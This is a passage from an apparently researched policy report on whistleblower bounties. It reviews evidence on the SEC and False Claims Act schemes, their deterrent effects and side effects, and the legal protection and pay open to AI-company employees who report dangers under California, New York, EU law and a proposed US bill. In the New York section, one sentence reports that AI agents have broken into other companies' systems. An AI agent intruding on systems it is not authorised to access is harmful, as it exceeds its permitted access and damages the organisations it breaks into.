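Advocates of bounties often cite total penalties and awards. Beri and Baker mention more than $4 billion in penalties from the SEC's whistleblower programme between 2010 and 2023 and describe its record as strong. Bullock and Arnold call the programme highly successful, citing the $2.2 billion it had awarded by mid-2025. The fiscal 2026 awards bring that total to at least $2.35 billion.

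The figures below come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), its 2025 report and Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), except the 2024 tip count, which comes from Beri and Baker. The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards granted | People awarded | Enforcement actions | Money ordered from violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
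| 2024 | About 25,000 | Over $255 million | 47 | 583 | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | Over $60 million | 48 | 456 | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Over $158 million | 65 | 348 | $1.1 billion |

Between 2025 and 2026, whistleblower awards grew to more than two and a half times their 2025 level, while the money violators were ordered to pay fell by 94 percent. Most of the 2026 awards were for tips from a much earlier period. The 2025 total for money ordered is also unusual because it includes a judgment from a long-running case over an $8 billion Ponzi scheme. Legal 500 gives an adjusted figure of $2.7 billion for that year.

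Annual award totals are also volatile. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* puts the SEC's total for fiscal 2023 at $600 million, ten times its total for 2025. Fuson (2026) reports in *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission granted 15 awards totalling over $158 million. The SEC's total for the year has the same headline figure, apparently by coincidence, since Fuson was writing a week before the SEC's fiscal year ended.

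Tips stayed roughly level over these three years while enforcement actions fell by 40 percent. An agency's leaders decide how many cases to bring, so a bounty can attract more tips without leading to more enforcement. The SEC's current leaders say they prefer quality to quantity.

Even a steadily rising total would not show what the bounty had caused, because the SEC's accounts would look the same whatever would have happened without it. Suppose the SEC collects $20 million because of the engineer's tip and pays her $4 million. If she would have kept quiet without the reward, and nobody else would have found the deception, the bounty caused the whole recovery. If she would have kept quiet but the SEC would have found the deception two years later, the bounty brought the recovery forward by two years. If she would have reported out of conscience, the bounty caused none of the recovery and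 the SEC spent $4 million for nothing.

The much larger totals under the False Claims Act have the same problem. According to Dey and colleagues, whistleblowers filed 12,643 suits between 1987 and 2018, or 71 percent of all suits under the Act, and received more than $7 billion. The government has recovered more than $59 billion since Congress strengthened the Act in 1986. But when Congress increased whistleblowers' rewards, it also raised damages from double to triple the government's loss, and the penalty for each false claim from $2,000 to between $5,000 and $10,000. Those changes would have increased recoveries even if no additional insiders had come forward.

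Deterrence makes the totals harder still to interpret. A bounty that frightened every company into honesty would eventually recover nothing.

### Less misconduct in the first place

Researchers cannot easily test whether the SEC's scheme deters fraud because it applied to nearly every listed American company at once, in 2011. A fall in fraud after that date could have many causes, including the rest of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that created the scheme.

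*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing companies whose employees could already earn a bounty with companies whose employees could not. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false claims laws broad enough to cover financial fraud. If one of these states' pension funds owned shares in a company that falsified its accounts, the company had arguably defrauded the state, and an insider who reported it could claim a reward. The SEC's scheme changed less for these companies than for the others, so if bounties deter fraud, it should have fallen more at the others after 2011.

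Berger and Lee measured improvement with the F-score, which uses a company's accounts to estimate the probability that managers have manipulated them. They report that the score of the newly exposed companies fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to the others, depending on the statistical model.

Bounties could deter misconduct in two ways. Managers considering fraud might decide against it because too many employees would know. Honest managers, who can't be sure what their subordinates are doing, might tighten controls and correct problems before someone reports them.

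Berger and Lee converted their result into money using two rough estimates from other researchers: about 11.2 percent of large listed companies are committing fraud at any time, and fraud costs investors about 1.7 percent of the companies' market value each year. Reducing both figures by 17 percent, the middle of Berger and Lee's range, implies that the scheme prevents fraud at about 1.9 percent of large companies and saves about 0.29 percent of market value a year. For companies worth $100 billion in total, that is $290 million a year, far more than the bounties could plausibly cost.

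The calculation makes the big assumption that a 17 percent lower F-score means 17 percent fewer frauds. A manager who gives up aggressive but legal accounting lowers the score without preventing any fraud, and one who learns to hide a fraud better might lower it too. The comparison also assumes that nothing else affected the two groups differently around 2011, but companies that attract state pension funds may well differ from those that don't. Berger and Lee did not estimate the scheme's costs.

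The Dodd-Frank Act introduced rewards and protection against retaliation together, so the protection could also explain part of the fall in the score. State laws provide some evidence that money mattered. Berger and Lee found that the estimated probability of fraud fell by 11.5 percent after companies became exposed to a general state law, and fell further where the law gave whistleblowers stronger financial incentives. Lee's earlier dissertation estimated a 7 percent reduction from state laws. Both reductions are meaningful, but the gap between them suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method of analysis.

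CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) reports a similar finding from a working paper by Wiedman and Zhu. They looked at accruals, the part of reported earnings that doesn't correspond to cash received or paid in the same period. A model predicts a company's accruals from its cash flows, revenue and property, and unusually large deviations from that prediction can mean that managers are stretching the rules. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, but this one also comes from company accounts and has much the same weakness as the F-score.

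### What happened to the whistleblowers

Dey and colleagues also tracked up to 1,168 of the employees who had sued. According to the whistleblowers' own court filings, most employers ignored the problem when the employee raised it, about 10 percent tried to cover it up, and only 6 percent opened an internal investigation. By the same accounts, employers fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases and refrained from any retaliation in only 21 percent.

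These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and employees whose companies fixed the problem had little reason to sue. The rate of retaliation among everyone who reports fraud is probably lower than 79 percent.

The longer-term results are less bleak. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job within about a year. Fifty-two percent took a job at least as good as the old one, 10 percent took a worse one, and 21 percent became self-employed. About eight years after the lawsuit, 58 percent had a job at least as good as the one they had lost, though 42 percent were working in a different industry. People whose careers had collapsed may be less likely to keep such a profile, so these figures could overstate how well whistleblowers recover.

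Dey and colleagues therefore also searched public records and compared each whistleblower with a coworker of the same gender and similar age and position at the same company. Whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, even ten years later. They were more likely to face court judgments and claims on their property soon after reporting, but no more likely to go bankrupt. The researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces.

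The income figures are seriously limited because Dey and colleagues had no salary data and used the median income of each person's neighbourhood instead. A whistleblower who lost half her salary but did not move would show no loss in these figures.

A whistleblower could expect an estimated reward of about $140,000, enough to cover an annual loss of $6,500 for more than 21 years. This is an average, though. If only 30 percent of suits settle and the rest pay nothing, successful whistleblowers receive about $470,000 each and the others get no compensation for their losses.

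Still, this is more encouraging than the earlier evidence. For their influential 2010 study of corporate fraud, Dyck, Morse and Zingales had information on only 17 employee whistleblowers. Dey and colleagues report that 82 percent of those whistleblowers had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different responsibilities.

The sums look different for AI employees. At the $557,000 median pay that Ganz and Koch quoted for Anthropic engineers, an 8.6 percent loss is about $48,000 a year, and $140,000 would cover less than three years of it. This excludes any equity the employee forfeits by leaving.

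### What motivated well-known whistleblowers

The studies of lawsuits show how many people reported, but little about why. Beri and Baker looked for motives in interviews, news stories and academic articles about the 30 whistleblowers in their sample, spending 90 to 180 minutes on each case. They found moral motives in at least 87 percent of cases and concluded that at least a third of the whistleblowers had acted partly out of a grudge.

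Money played a part in eight cases. In five of them, the whistleblower hoped for a reward from outside the organisation. In five, including some of the same cases, the whistleblower could expect a financial benefit from their own employer, as an auditor might for uncovering a problem. Money might have been the only motive in one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme and did not work for Madoff.

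Only four of the 30 had used a legal route that could have paid them, which is too few to estimate the effect of a bounty. Three had sued under the False Claims Act, two of them successfully, and the fourth had filed a retaliation claim.

A whistleblower can have both moral and financial motives. In the engineer's calculation, the expected loss from retaliation was $1.2 million and the expected award was $600,000. If she values doing the right thing at $800,000, she reports only if there is a bounty. She could still truthfully tell an interviewer afterwards that she acted for moral reasons.

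Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues of 26 drug-industry whistleblowers who had filed qui tam suits and could collect a share of any money recovered. The whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their top three motives. People have an obvious reason to describe themselves this way, but the study at least suggests that not everyone a bounty attracts is motivated mainly by money.

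Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, and the social consequences they expected discouraged at least 47 percent. At least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report. The true figures could be far higher, up to 83 percent for both retaliation and doubt, because many of the sources did not cover these questions. A bounty can compensate people for retaliation and social consequences, but it does little for someone who thinks the authorities will ignore her.

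Beri and Baker drew their famous cases from lists published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an organisation that works with whistleblowers. About three-quarters of the cases were American. In every case, the whistleblower eventually succeeded. Beri and Baker took notes on colleagues who had stayed silent and used them when judging motives, but the information was too sparse to publish.

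The bias towards famous cases affects some findings more than others. Only 13 percent of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, for example, probably because anonymous people seldom become famous. The finding that people turn to outsiders when internal reports fail is more reliable, because studies without this bias have found the same.

### How far the evidence applies to AI safety

Insiders at AI companies probably respond to money much as insiders elsewhere do, though they may need larger rewards. The other results depend more on features of fraud that a safety danger may lack.

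A new AI office might not be able to turn additional reports into successful cases at anything like the rate the Justice Department achieves for fraud against the government. In a fraud case, an investigator can check the invoice, the payment and the rule about what the invoice should have said. In a case about a dangerous AI model, test results, internal messages and the memo approving its release could show what the company knew, but whether the danger was serious is often a matter for expert judgement. Two competent evaluators might disagree about whether an attacker could really use the model to cripple a power grid. The Justice Department also has decades of practice in separating strong fraud cases from weak ones, while a new AI office would have none.

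People do report safety problems successfully. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 whistleblowers, 20 percent of the cases concerned safety violations, compared with 23 percent for fraud. However, the sample can't show how many safety reports failed, and most of the whistleblowers had no prospect of a bounty.

Speed also matters more when the misconduct involves dangerous AI. Most of the wrongdoing in the sample was ongoing, and where its end date was known, it had typically lasted about three years. A company can repay the money from a three-year fraud with interest. But if an AI company plans to release a dangerous model next month, an investigation that takes years may lead to a large fine and a large award without preventing the harm. Dey and colleagues took longer investigations as a sign of good information, but here they would be a serious drawback.

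Deterrence might, in principle, carry over better. A manager who knows that any of 30 evaluators could earn millions by reporting a concealed test result has a good reason not to conceal it. She also has a reason to look for problems nobody has told her about. But both reasons are weak where no law forbids the conduct.

It would be hard to tell whether such deterrence worked. Researchers have no equivalent of the F-score for AI safety, and severe accidents may be too rare to use as a measure. Even if a bounty halved each frontier developer's chance of a severe accident from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, ten developers would have an average of one accident over ten years instead of two, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. An evaluation would have to use outcomes that can be observed more often, such as the number of reports that investigators confirmed and the time companies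 took to fix the problems.

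## What harm can bounties do?

A bounty that uncovers fraud can still have side effects, and critics raise six main objections. The best supported is that a small payment can deter people who would have reported for moral reasons. There is also fairly direct evidence that bounty schemes attract many worthless tips and that some insiders report late, though bounties may not cause the delay. The evidence is weaker for the claims that employees skip their company's internal channel and that lawyers capture the scheme, and weakest for the claim that colleagues stop trusting one another.

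### Britain's advice against rewards

Two British financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), made several of these objections in July 2014, when they advised Parliament not to introduce rewards. Their officials had visited the American agencies the previous autumn, and the FCA had lent the SEC a member of staff to study its scheme.

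The FCA and PRA's *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) concludes that rewards would be unlikely to bring more or better reports, and that there was no empirical evidence that they had done so in the United States. Rewards paid as a share of fines would also reach very few whistleblowers, because less than 1 percent of British whistleblowing cases led to a fine. Whistleblowers had told the regulators that they wanted better protection for everyone rather than large payments to a few. The regulators proposed to make companies set up effective internal reporting channels, with a senior manager accountable for each.

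They could also point out that reporting was growing without rewards. The number of whistleblowing cases at the FCA rose by 55 percent in 2012 and 42 percent in 2013, more than doubling in two years, though it might have grown even faster with rewards.

Government officials and others continued to rely on the British note after it was published, according to *Creating an Effective Anti-Corruption Program* (2018), a rebuttal from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group. Nyreröd's *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes* says the note cited no research and contained numerous inaccurate statements. *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) says more generally that even important institutions have made claims about rewards that have no empirical backing or contradict independent research.

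The critics are right about the evidence. Dyck, Morse and Zingales had published their study of corporate fraud four years before the note. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, cite its finding that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in industries where the False Claims Act offered them a reward, and 14 percent where it did not. This comparison is not conclusive, because industries differ in many other ways, but it was evidence, and the later work by Dey and colleagues is stronger. The regulators had also looked very early, when hardly anyone had qualified for an award under the 2010 law.

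Their point about the other 99 percent is stronger. The hope of a bounty may persuade people to report, but most of them will get nothing and will still need protection from retaliation. This is a good reason not to rely on bounties alone.

### Displacing moral motives

Offering to pay an employee for reporting a danger may weaken her sense of duty to report it, because reporting starts to look like selling information. Economists call this crowding out. In the engineer's inequality, a bounty adds an expected award but may lower *M*, the value she places on doing the right thing. If a guaranteed $1,000 halves an *M* of $10,000, her net incentive to report falls by $4,000. A guaranteed $1 million would far outweigh the same $5,000 loss in *M*.

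Feldman and Lobel (2010) found roughly this pattern in a survey of 2,081 American employees, published in the Texas Law Review as *The Incentives Matrix*. They asked people to imagine working for a construction company that used inferior parts in a public highway and skipped required quality tests, so that the government overpaid by about $10 million. Eight randomly selected groups read about different laws. Some laws offered a reward of $1,000 or $1 million, while others protected whistleblowers or imposed a duty to report, in one case with a $10,000 fine for keeping quiet. People then rated their likelihood of reporting from 1 to 10.

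The group that read only about a $1,000 reward gave the lowest ratings, and the group that read about both a duty and a $1 million reward gave the highest. Among people who considered the misconduct very serious, ratings did not differ significantly between the laws. Among the rest, the small reward again produced the lowest ratings, while the large one raised ratings to about the level of those who took the misconduct more seriously.

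The survey can't show that $1,000 is worse than having no law at all, because every group read about some law. Feldman and Lobel also report in a footnote that the crowding-out effect was significant only for women and for predictions about other people. And participants only predicted what they would do. They rated their own likelihood of reporting at 8.4 on average but that of most people at 5.5, so many probably overestimated their own.

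Butler and colleagues ran an experiment with small amounts of real money. They assigned 471 students to "firms", each with a manager and two employees, or to a "public" of six. A manager could break the law, which raised the firm's earnings but cost each member of the public $1. Employees decided in advance whether to report a manager who did this. Reporting cost them $2.50, but in some sessions a reward left them $2.50 better off instead.

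The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the law-breaking cost them money, and whether they could send a whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The table gives the share of employees willing to report:

| What the public knew and could do | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the harm, could not send faces | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of the harm, could send faces | 9% | 40% |
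| Aware of the harm, could not send faces | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of the harm, could send faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward at least tripled reporting in three of the four settings, and it did not weaken the effect of public approval. In the fourth setting, where the public knew about the harm but couldn't respond to the whistleblower, the reward had no effect. Butler and colleagues openly speculate that visible harm gives people a stronger moral motive, which the money then displaces. Each condition had only about 26 employees, so the experiment should be replicated before anyone bases policy on this exception. If the exception is real, it could matter for AI, because a confidential tip about a publicly known danger resembles that setting.

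In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance, and offered some of them money for reporting absences. He found that the money could backfire when employees believed their reports might get colleagues penalized, and he attributes this to a moral aversion to taking money for harming others. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes another experiment, in which rewards reduced reporting in certain contexts.

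Reporting an absent teacher or clerk is very different from reporting a company that hides a dangerous test result, and people may feel fewer qualms about reporting their bosses than their peers. The main reply to this objection, though, is that American bounties are usually large. In Feldman and Lobel's survey, a $1,000 reward was one ten-thousandth of the government's loss. A sole SEC whistleblower gets more than $100,000 if the agency collects the full sanction. Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards led to more lawsuits by real employees, so any crowding out at that scale was too weak to outweigh the incentive.

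The Justice Department's new payments of $10,000 to $30,000 are closer to the range where crowding out might matter. A legislature can't solve the problem just by raising every award. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Zheng and Nan suggesting that very large rewards can also be counterproductive. In Feldman and Lobel's survey, combining a large reward with a legal duty to report did best, perhaps because the duty lets people feel they are obeying the law rather than selling information.

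### Weak and false tips

Anyone can file a report in the hope of a reward, so a bounty may attract people with rumours, grudges or old news. Staff have to read their reports before rejecting them. The British regulators also worried that malicious reports would damage innocent people's reputations.

The two prolific senders accounted for about 44 percent of the SEC's tips in fiscal 2025 and at least 56 percent in 2024. The SEC also barred five people from its scheme in 2025 for making frivolous claims for awards, which it says slow down the review of better claims. It can permanently bar anyone who makes three such claims. But this rule concerns claims for awards, so it wouldn't stop someone who sends thousands of tips and never claims an award.

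The harm from weak tips is harder to measure because the SEC's 2025 report doesn't give waiting times for tips or claims. Staff can probably dismiss most tips from a familiar sender quickly. Ten minutes on each of the 12,000 would total 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one employee. An hour on each of the other 15,000 would keep seven or eight people busy for a year. The SEC can handle this workload, but a new AI office with a dozen staff might struggle, especially if a specialist needed a whole day to judge whether a claim about a model's abilities was credible.

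Larger rewards might well lower the quality of tips without lowering the quality of lawsuits. Supporters of bounties can point out that the extra lawsuits in the study by Dey and colleagues were no weaker than the rest. But someone has to draft and file a lawsuit, and a lawyer working for a share of the proceeds has little reason to take a hopeless one. Tips sent through an online form do not pass through that filter.

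The British regulators reported that none of the American agencies had seen a significant increase in the number of reports. This is hard to reconcile with their fear of opportunists, because if rewards had attracted many bad reports, the total should have risen.

### Waiting for a larger award

Because the award is a share of the sanction, an insider might earn more by letting the wrongdoing grow. Suppose an engineer expects a sanction of $20 million if she reports now and $30 million if she waits a year. At a 20 percent share, waiting would raise her award from $4 million to $6 million.

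But a colleague might report first, or an investigator might contact her, and she could then lose the award. Waiting earns her more on average only if her chance of avoiding both is above two-thirds. If the SEC cut her share to 15 percent for the delay, she would get $4.5 million, and that chance would have to be above 89 percent.

The SEC reduced eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025, up from three the year before, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. Since only 48 people received awards in 2025, late reporting is probably not rare among successful whistleblowers. The numbers don't show how many of the late reporters were waiting for a larger award. Some may have feared for their careers or hoped that their managers would fix the problem.

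A bounty can also make people report sooner. Feldman and Lobel suggest that employees who expect others to come forward may race to collect the reward. People in their survey thought a large reward would influence strangers much more than themselves, and anyone who believes this has good reason to worry that someone else will report first.

If the penalty for releasing a dangerous AI model depends on the damage, an insider's award would be largest after a disaster that an earlier report might have prevented.

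### Skipping the internal channel

If a regulator offers millions and the compliance office offers nothing, employees may go straight to the regulator, and the company may lose its chance to fix the problem early. Mondaq raises this objection to a reward scheme proposed by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. The British regulators, who were trying to improve companies' internal reporting channels at the time, feared the same effect.

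Those channels seem worth protecting. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

Stubben and Welch reported the size of the effect, based on an earlier version of the study, in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies whose use of internal systems was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly heavy user, had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements.

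Good management might explain why some companies had both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Companies that used their reporting systems more were older and more profitable, while those with weak governance or signs of manipulated earnings used them less. But if the number of reports mainly reflected how much was going wrong, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch's explanation, that reports help managers deal with problems early, is plausible, but this association can't prove it.

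None of this shows that bounties reduce internal reporting. The share of award recipients who first raised the matter inside their company can't show whether they do, because it leaves out employees whose companies fixed the problem after an internal report and those who went straight to the SEC and received no award. Defenders of the SEC's scheme often put that share at about three-quarters, but the SEC's 2025 report gives no such figure.

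The 75 percent figure also can't show how many winners would have gone to their employer first without a bounty. If 90 percent would have, the bounty diverted 15 out of every 100. If only 60 percent would have, the scheme increased internal reporting, perhaps because the SEC's rules reward it.

Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards did not lead more whistleblowers to skip internal reporting, which is the best evidence against this objection. But they studied people who eventually sued and increases in an existing reward, so a completely new bounty could have a larger effect.

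Companies can also compete with the regulator for reports. Butler and colleagues point out that their experiment could equally represent a company that rewards internal reports with a pay rise or promotion. A frontier developer worried about losing reports to a government office could offer its own bonuses.

### Lawyers and repeat players

The law professor Alexander Platt argues that law firms and repeat players capture the SEC's scheme. Many whistleblowers' lawyers are paid only if their client wins an award, so they have reason to prefer cases likely to bring a large penalty that the agency can easily collect. Firms that know the agency's staff and habits may also be better at getting their clients' tips noticed. An engineer with good evidence but no lawyer could lose out to someone with weaker evidence and a well-connected firm.

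The British regulators found that the American schemes had generated significant legal fees for both whistleblowers and companies, and were complex and costly to administer. High fees weaken the incentive to report, though they don't prove capture. If a lawyer took a third of the $4 million award, the engineer would keep about $2.7 million. To break even financially, she would then need a 45 percent chance of an award, up from 30 percent.

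In the lawyers' defence, those who are paid only if they win have a strong reason to turn away hopeless cases, which saves the agency work. Butler and colleagues also cite a series of articles by Engstrom as showing that the data don't support several of the distortions critics expected from the False Claims Act. To test for capture at the SEC, a researcher would ideally compare how it treats equally good tips from different law firms and from people without a lawyer. Outsiders would find that difficult because the tips are confidential.

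### Distrust among colleagues

If a colleague could earn millions by reporting a careless remark, people might stop sharing doubts or writing them down. This would do serious harm in an AI company, where safety work depends on staff admitting mistakes. The British regulators feared that traders might lure others into an insider-dealing conspiracy and then report them for money. The SEC's limits on awards to people who planned the misconduct make such a scheme less attractive.

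People in Feldman and Lobel's survey had less respect for a colleague who reported under a law that offered a reward. But even the lowest average ratings were above 7 out of 10, and the researchers warn against making too much of the difference. People also predicted that a whistleblower would get less support from friends at work (5.5) than from family (8.1), and these predictions did not depend on whether the law offered a reward. So people expect reporting to strain relationships at work, but they don't seem to think a bounty makes the strain worse.

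Butler and colleagues wanted to measure directly whether reports damaged cooperation, so they had members of each firm play a cooperation game before and after the whistleblowing stage. Someone actually reported in only 3 of the 103 firms, which was too few to tell.

History may explain why the objection persuades people despite little evidence for it. In Whistleblower Network News' *Theo Nyreröd Busting the Myths of Whistleblower Rewards*, Nyreröd links European suspicion of rewards to the Nazi and Soviet dictatorships, which relied heavily on citizens informing on one another. That history isn't evidence of how bounties affect a modern workplace. The SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so its scheme gives employees little reason to report one another's minor lapses.

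## What protection and pay can an AI employee who reports a danger expect today?

Legislators have mostly chosen to protect AI whistleblowers without paying them, as British regulators recommended for finance. At the end of 2026, an employee who reports a dangerous model can expect a reward only if the same facts qualify under an existing scheme, such as the SEC's rewards for reporting that a company misled investors. Whether the law protects her job depends on where she works, what she does there, whom she tells and, in most places, whether the danger involves a breach of the law.

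### California

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Its special whistleblower protection covers only employees who work in California and are responsible for assessing or managing risk, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). This guide for staff at AI companies was written by two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of advanced models.

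SB 53 protects an employee in this group who reports that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her supervisor, or a colleague in the same group who has authority to investigate. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause for her belief. SB 53 doesn't protect her if she tells a newspaper.

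Developers with revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting and send anyone who reports monthly updates on the company's response, which is more than the SEC offers its whistleblowers.

An employee protected by SB 53 can sue if the company punishes her for reporting a danger. She first has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The court can make the company pay her lawyers and can order it to stop retaliating while the case continues. The law does not provide a reward for reporting.

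Everyone else who works for these companies in California relies on an older state law that protects reports of legal violations to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague who can investigate. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises in its framework to run a certain test before each release and then skips it, it has broken the law, and the older law protects a software engineer with no risk duties who reports it.

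Bullock and Arnold wrote their hypothetical before California passed SB 53. False statements about catastrophic risk can now violate that law, so the engineer would have a much better claim to protection if she worked in California. However, a company can still reduce what its staff can report by promising less in its framework.

### New York

New York protects reports of danger more broadly. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects an employee who reports anything she reasonably believes is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She doesn't need a job in risk management, and the danger doesn't have to be catastrophic. The law also covers former employees and many independent contractors. She can tell a supervisor or a public body, but she normally has to try to alert her employer before going to a public body. A court can order reinstatement,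 back pay and, for deliberate retaliation, punitive damages, but again the law offers no reward for reporting.

On 17 September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers to send her confidential complaints about unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies. According to Mondaq, she can already enforce the state's data-security law against a company and seek civil remedies for hacking under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. From 1 January 2027 she can also sue large developers that breach the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI.

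The hacking law could matter more than it would have a year ago, now that AI agents have broken into other companies' systems. But the attorney general's call for tips didn't create any new protection, and she can sue only over illegal conduct. An engineer could report a dangerous but lawful model and keep their job under section 740, but the attorney general would have no case to bring.

### The European Union

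The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum rules that each member state turns into national law. It protects current and former workers, contractors and job applicants who report breaches of certain EU laws, either inside the company or to a public authority. They can also go public in limited circumstances, for instance if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. A company that dismisses someone after a report has to prove it had another reason. The directive leaves the exact remedies to national law and provides no reward.

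Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that this protection was due to become enforceable in August for reports about the AI Act, for employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. The directive covers breaches of law rather than dangers as such, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may well be in breach.

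The European AI Office, which supervises these models, accepts reports through an online whistleblower tool. An engineer in San Francisco can use it, but at considerable risk, because Californian law probably governs her contract and SB 53 doesn't list foreign authorities among those she may tell. Her best argument might be the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the competent authorities information about systemic risks. It is doubtful that she could enforce that promise in court.

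### When the danger is also a fraud

If the company lied to investors about the danger, the engineer can claim an award from the SEC on the terms described earlier. The Dodd-Frank Act also entitles her to reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliates, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. The ruling undermines the SEC's 120-day rule, because if she tells the company first and it fires her before she files with the SEC, she keeps her chance of an award but can't use Dodd-Frank's protection. Another federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects internal reports, but mainly at listed companies.

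A whistleblower may receive nothing for reporting a small case. Legal 500 mentions that the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers for overstating their use of AI. The two firms paid $400,000 in total, well below the $1 million required for an SEC whistleblower award. An engineer whose employer made false safety claims to sell a model to a federal agency might do better under the False Claims Act, which has no such minimum.

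### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a US Senate bill, would protect AI employees nationwide. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, in any role, who report what they reasonably believe to be an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

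The danger clause is the most important part of the bill because it protects warnings about conduct that is still legal. An employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the model was dangerous and the response inadequate, not proof of the danger. This standard addresses the fair objection that "appropriately" is vague, since engineers and managers often disagree about which safeguards are enough. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades in the law protecting federal employees, and that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe.

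It's unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face incident and warned a government body. Under S. 1792, she would have had a strong case.

Under the bill, an employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to act. Employers would be forbidden to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass her for it. The bill would also forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which could plausibly cover a threat to cancel a former employee's equity, as Kokotajlo faced.

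Under the bill, a whistleblower who suffers retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial. The bill gives her up to six years to sue, but she would have to complain to the department first, probably within 90 days, because the bill uses the procedure of an existing aviation whistleblower law that sets that deadline. An engineer who spent four months looking for another job before calling a lawyer could miss it.

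If she wins, she gets her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Ganz and Koch quoted median pay of $557,000 for Anthropic engineers. At that salary, double back pay for a year out of work would be about $1.1 million if the court counted equity, or roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if it counted only cash. The bill doesn't mention equity, so she might have to argue for it as compensatory damages.

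The bill also invalidates any contract in which an employee gives up these rights or agrees to go to private arbitration first. It provides no reward and doesn't require companies to set up an internal reporting channel.

Here is how some typical reports would fare:

| Who reports what | Protected now? | Protected under S. 1792? |
|---|---|---|
| A risk evaluator in California warns the state attorney general of a catastrophic but lawful danger | Yes | Yes |
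| A chip engineer in California gives the same warning | Probably not | Yes |
| The chip engineer reports a breach of the company's published safety framework | Yes | Only if it also involves a serious danger or a federal violation |
| An engineer in New York warns her supervisor of a serious but lawful danger | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer in Texas gives the same warning | Probably not | Yes |
| A researcher tells an outside safety organisation about a danger | Generally not | No |

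AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to protect more people. Its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would also cover employees who help a colleague report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. Another AIWI proposal would extend protection to anyone with access to a system under a written agreement, which would include many outside evaluators.

AIWI also wants companies to be fined up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation. As the bill stands, a company that retaliates pays only what the whistleblower wins. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, even a $2 million judgment is only 0.01 percent of revenue, while a 1 percent fine would be $200 million.

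### Where the bill stands

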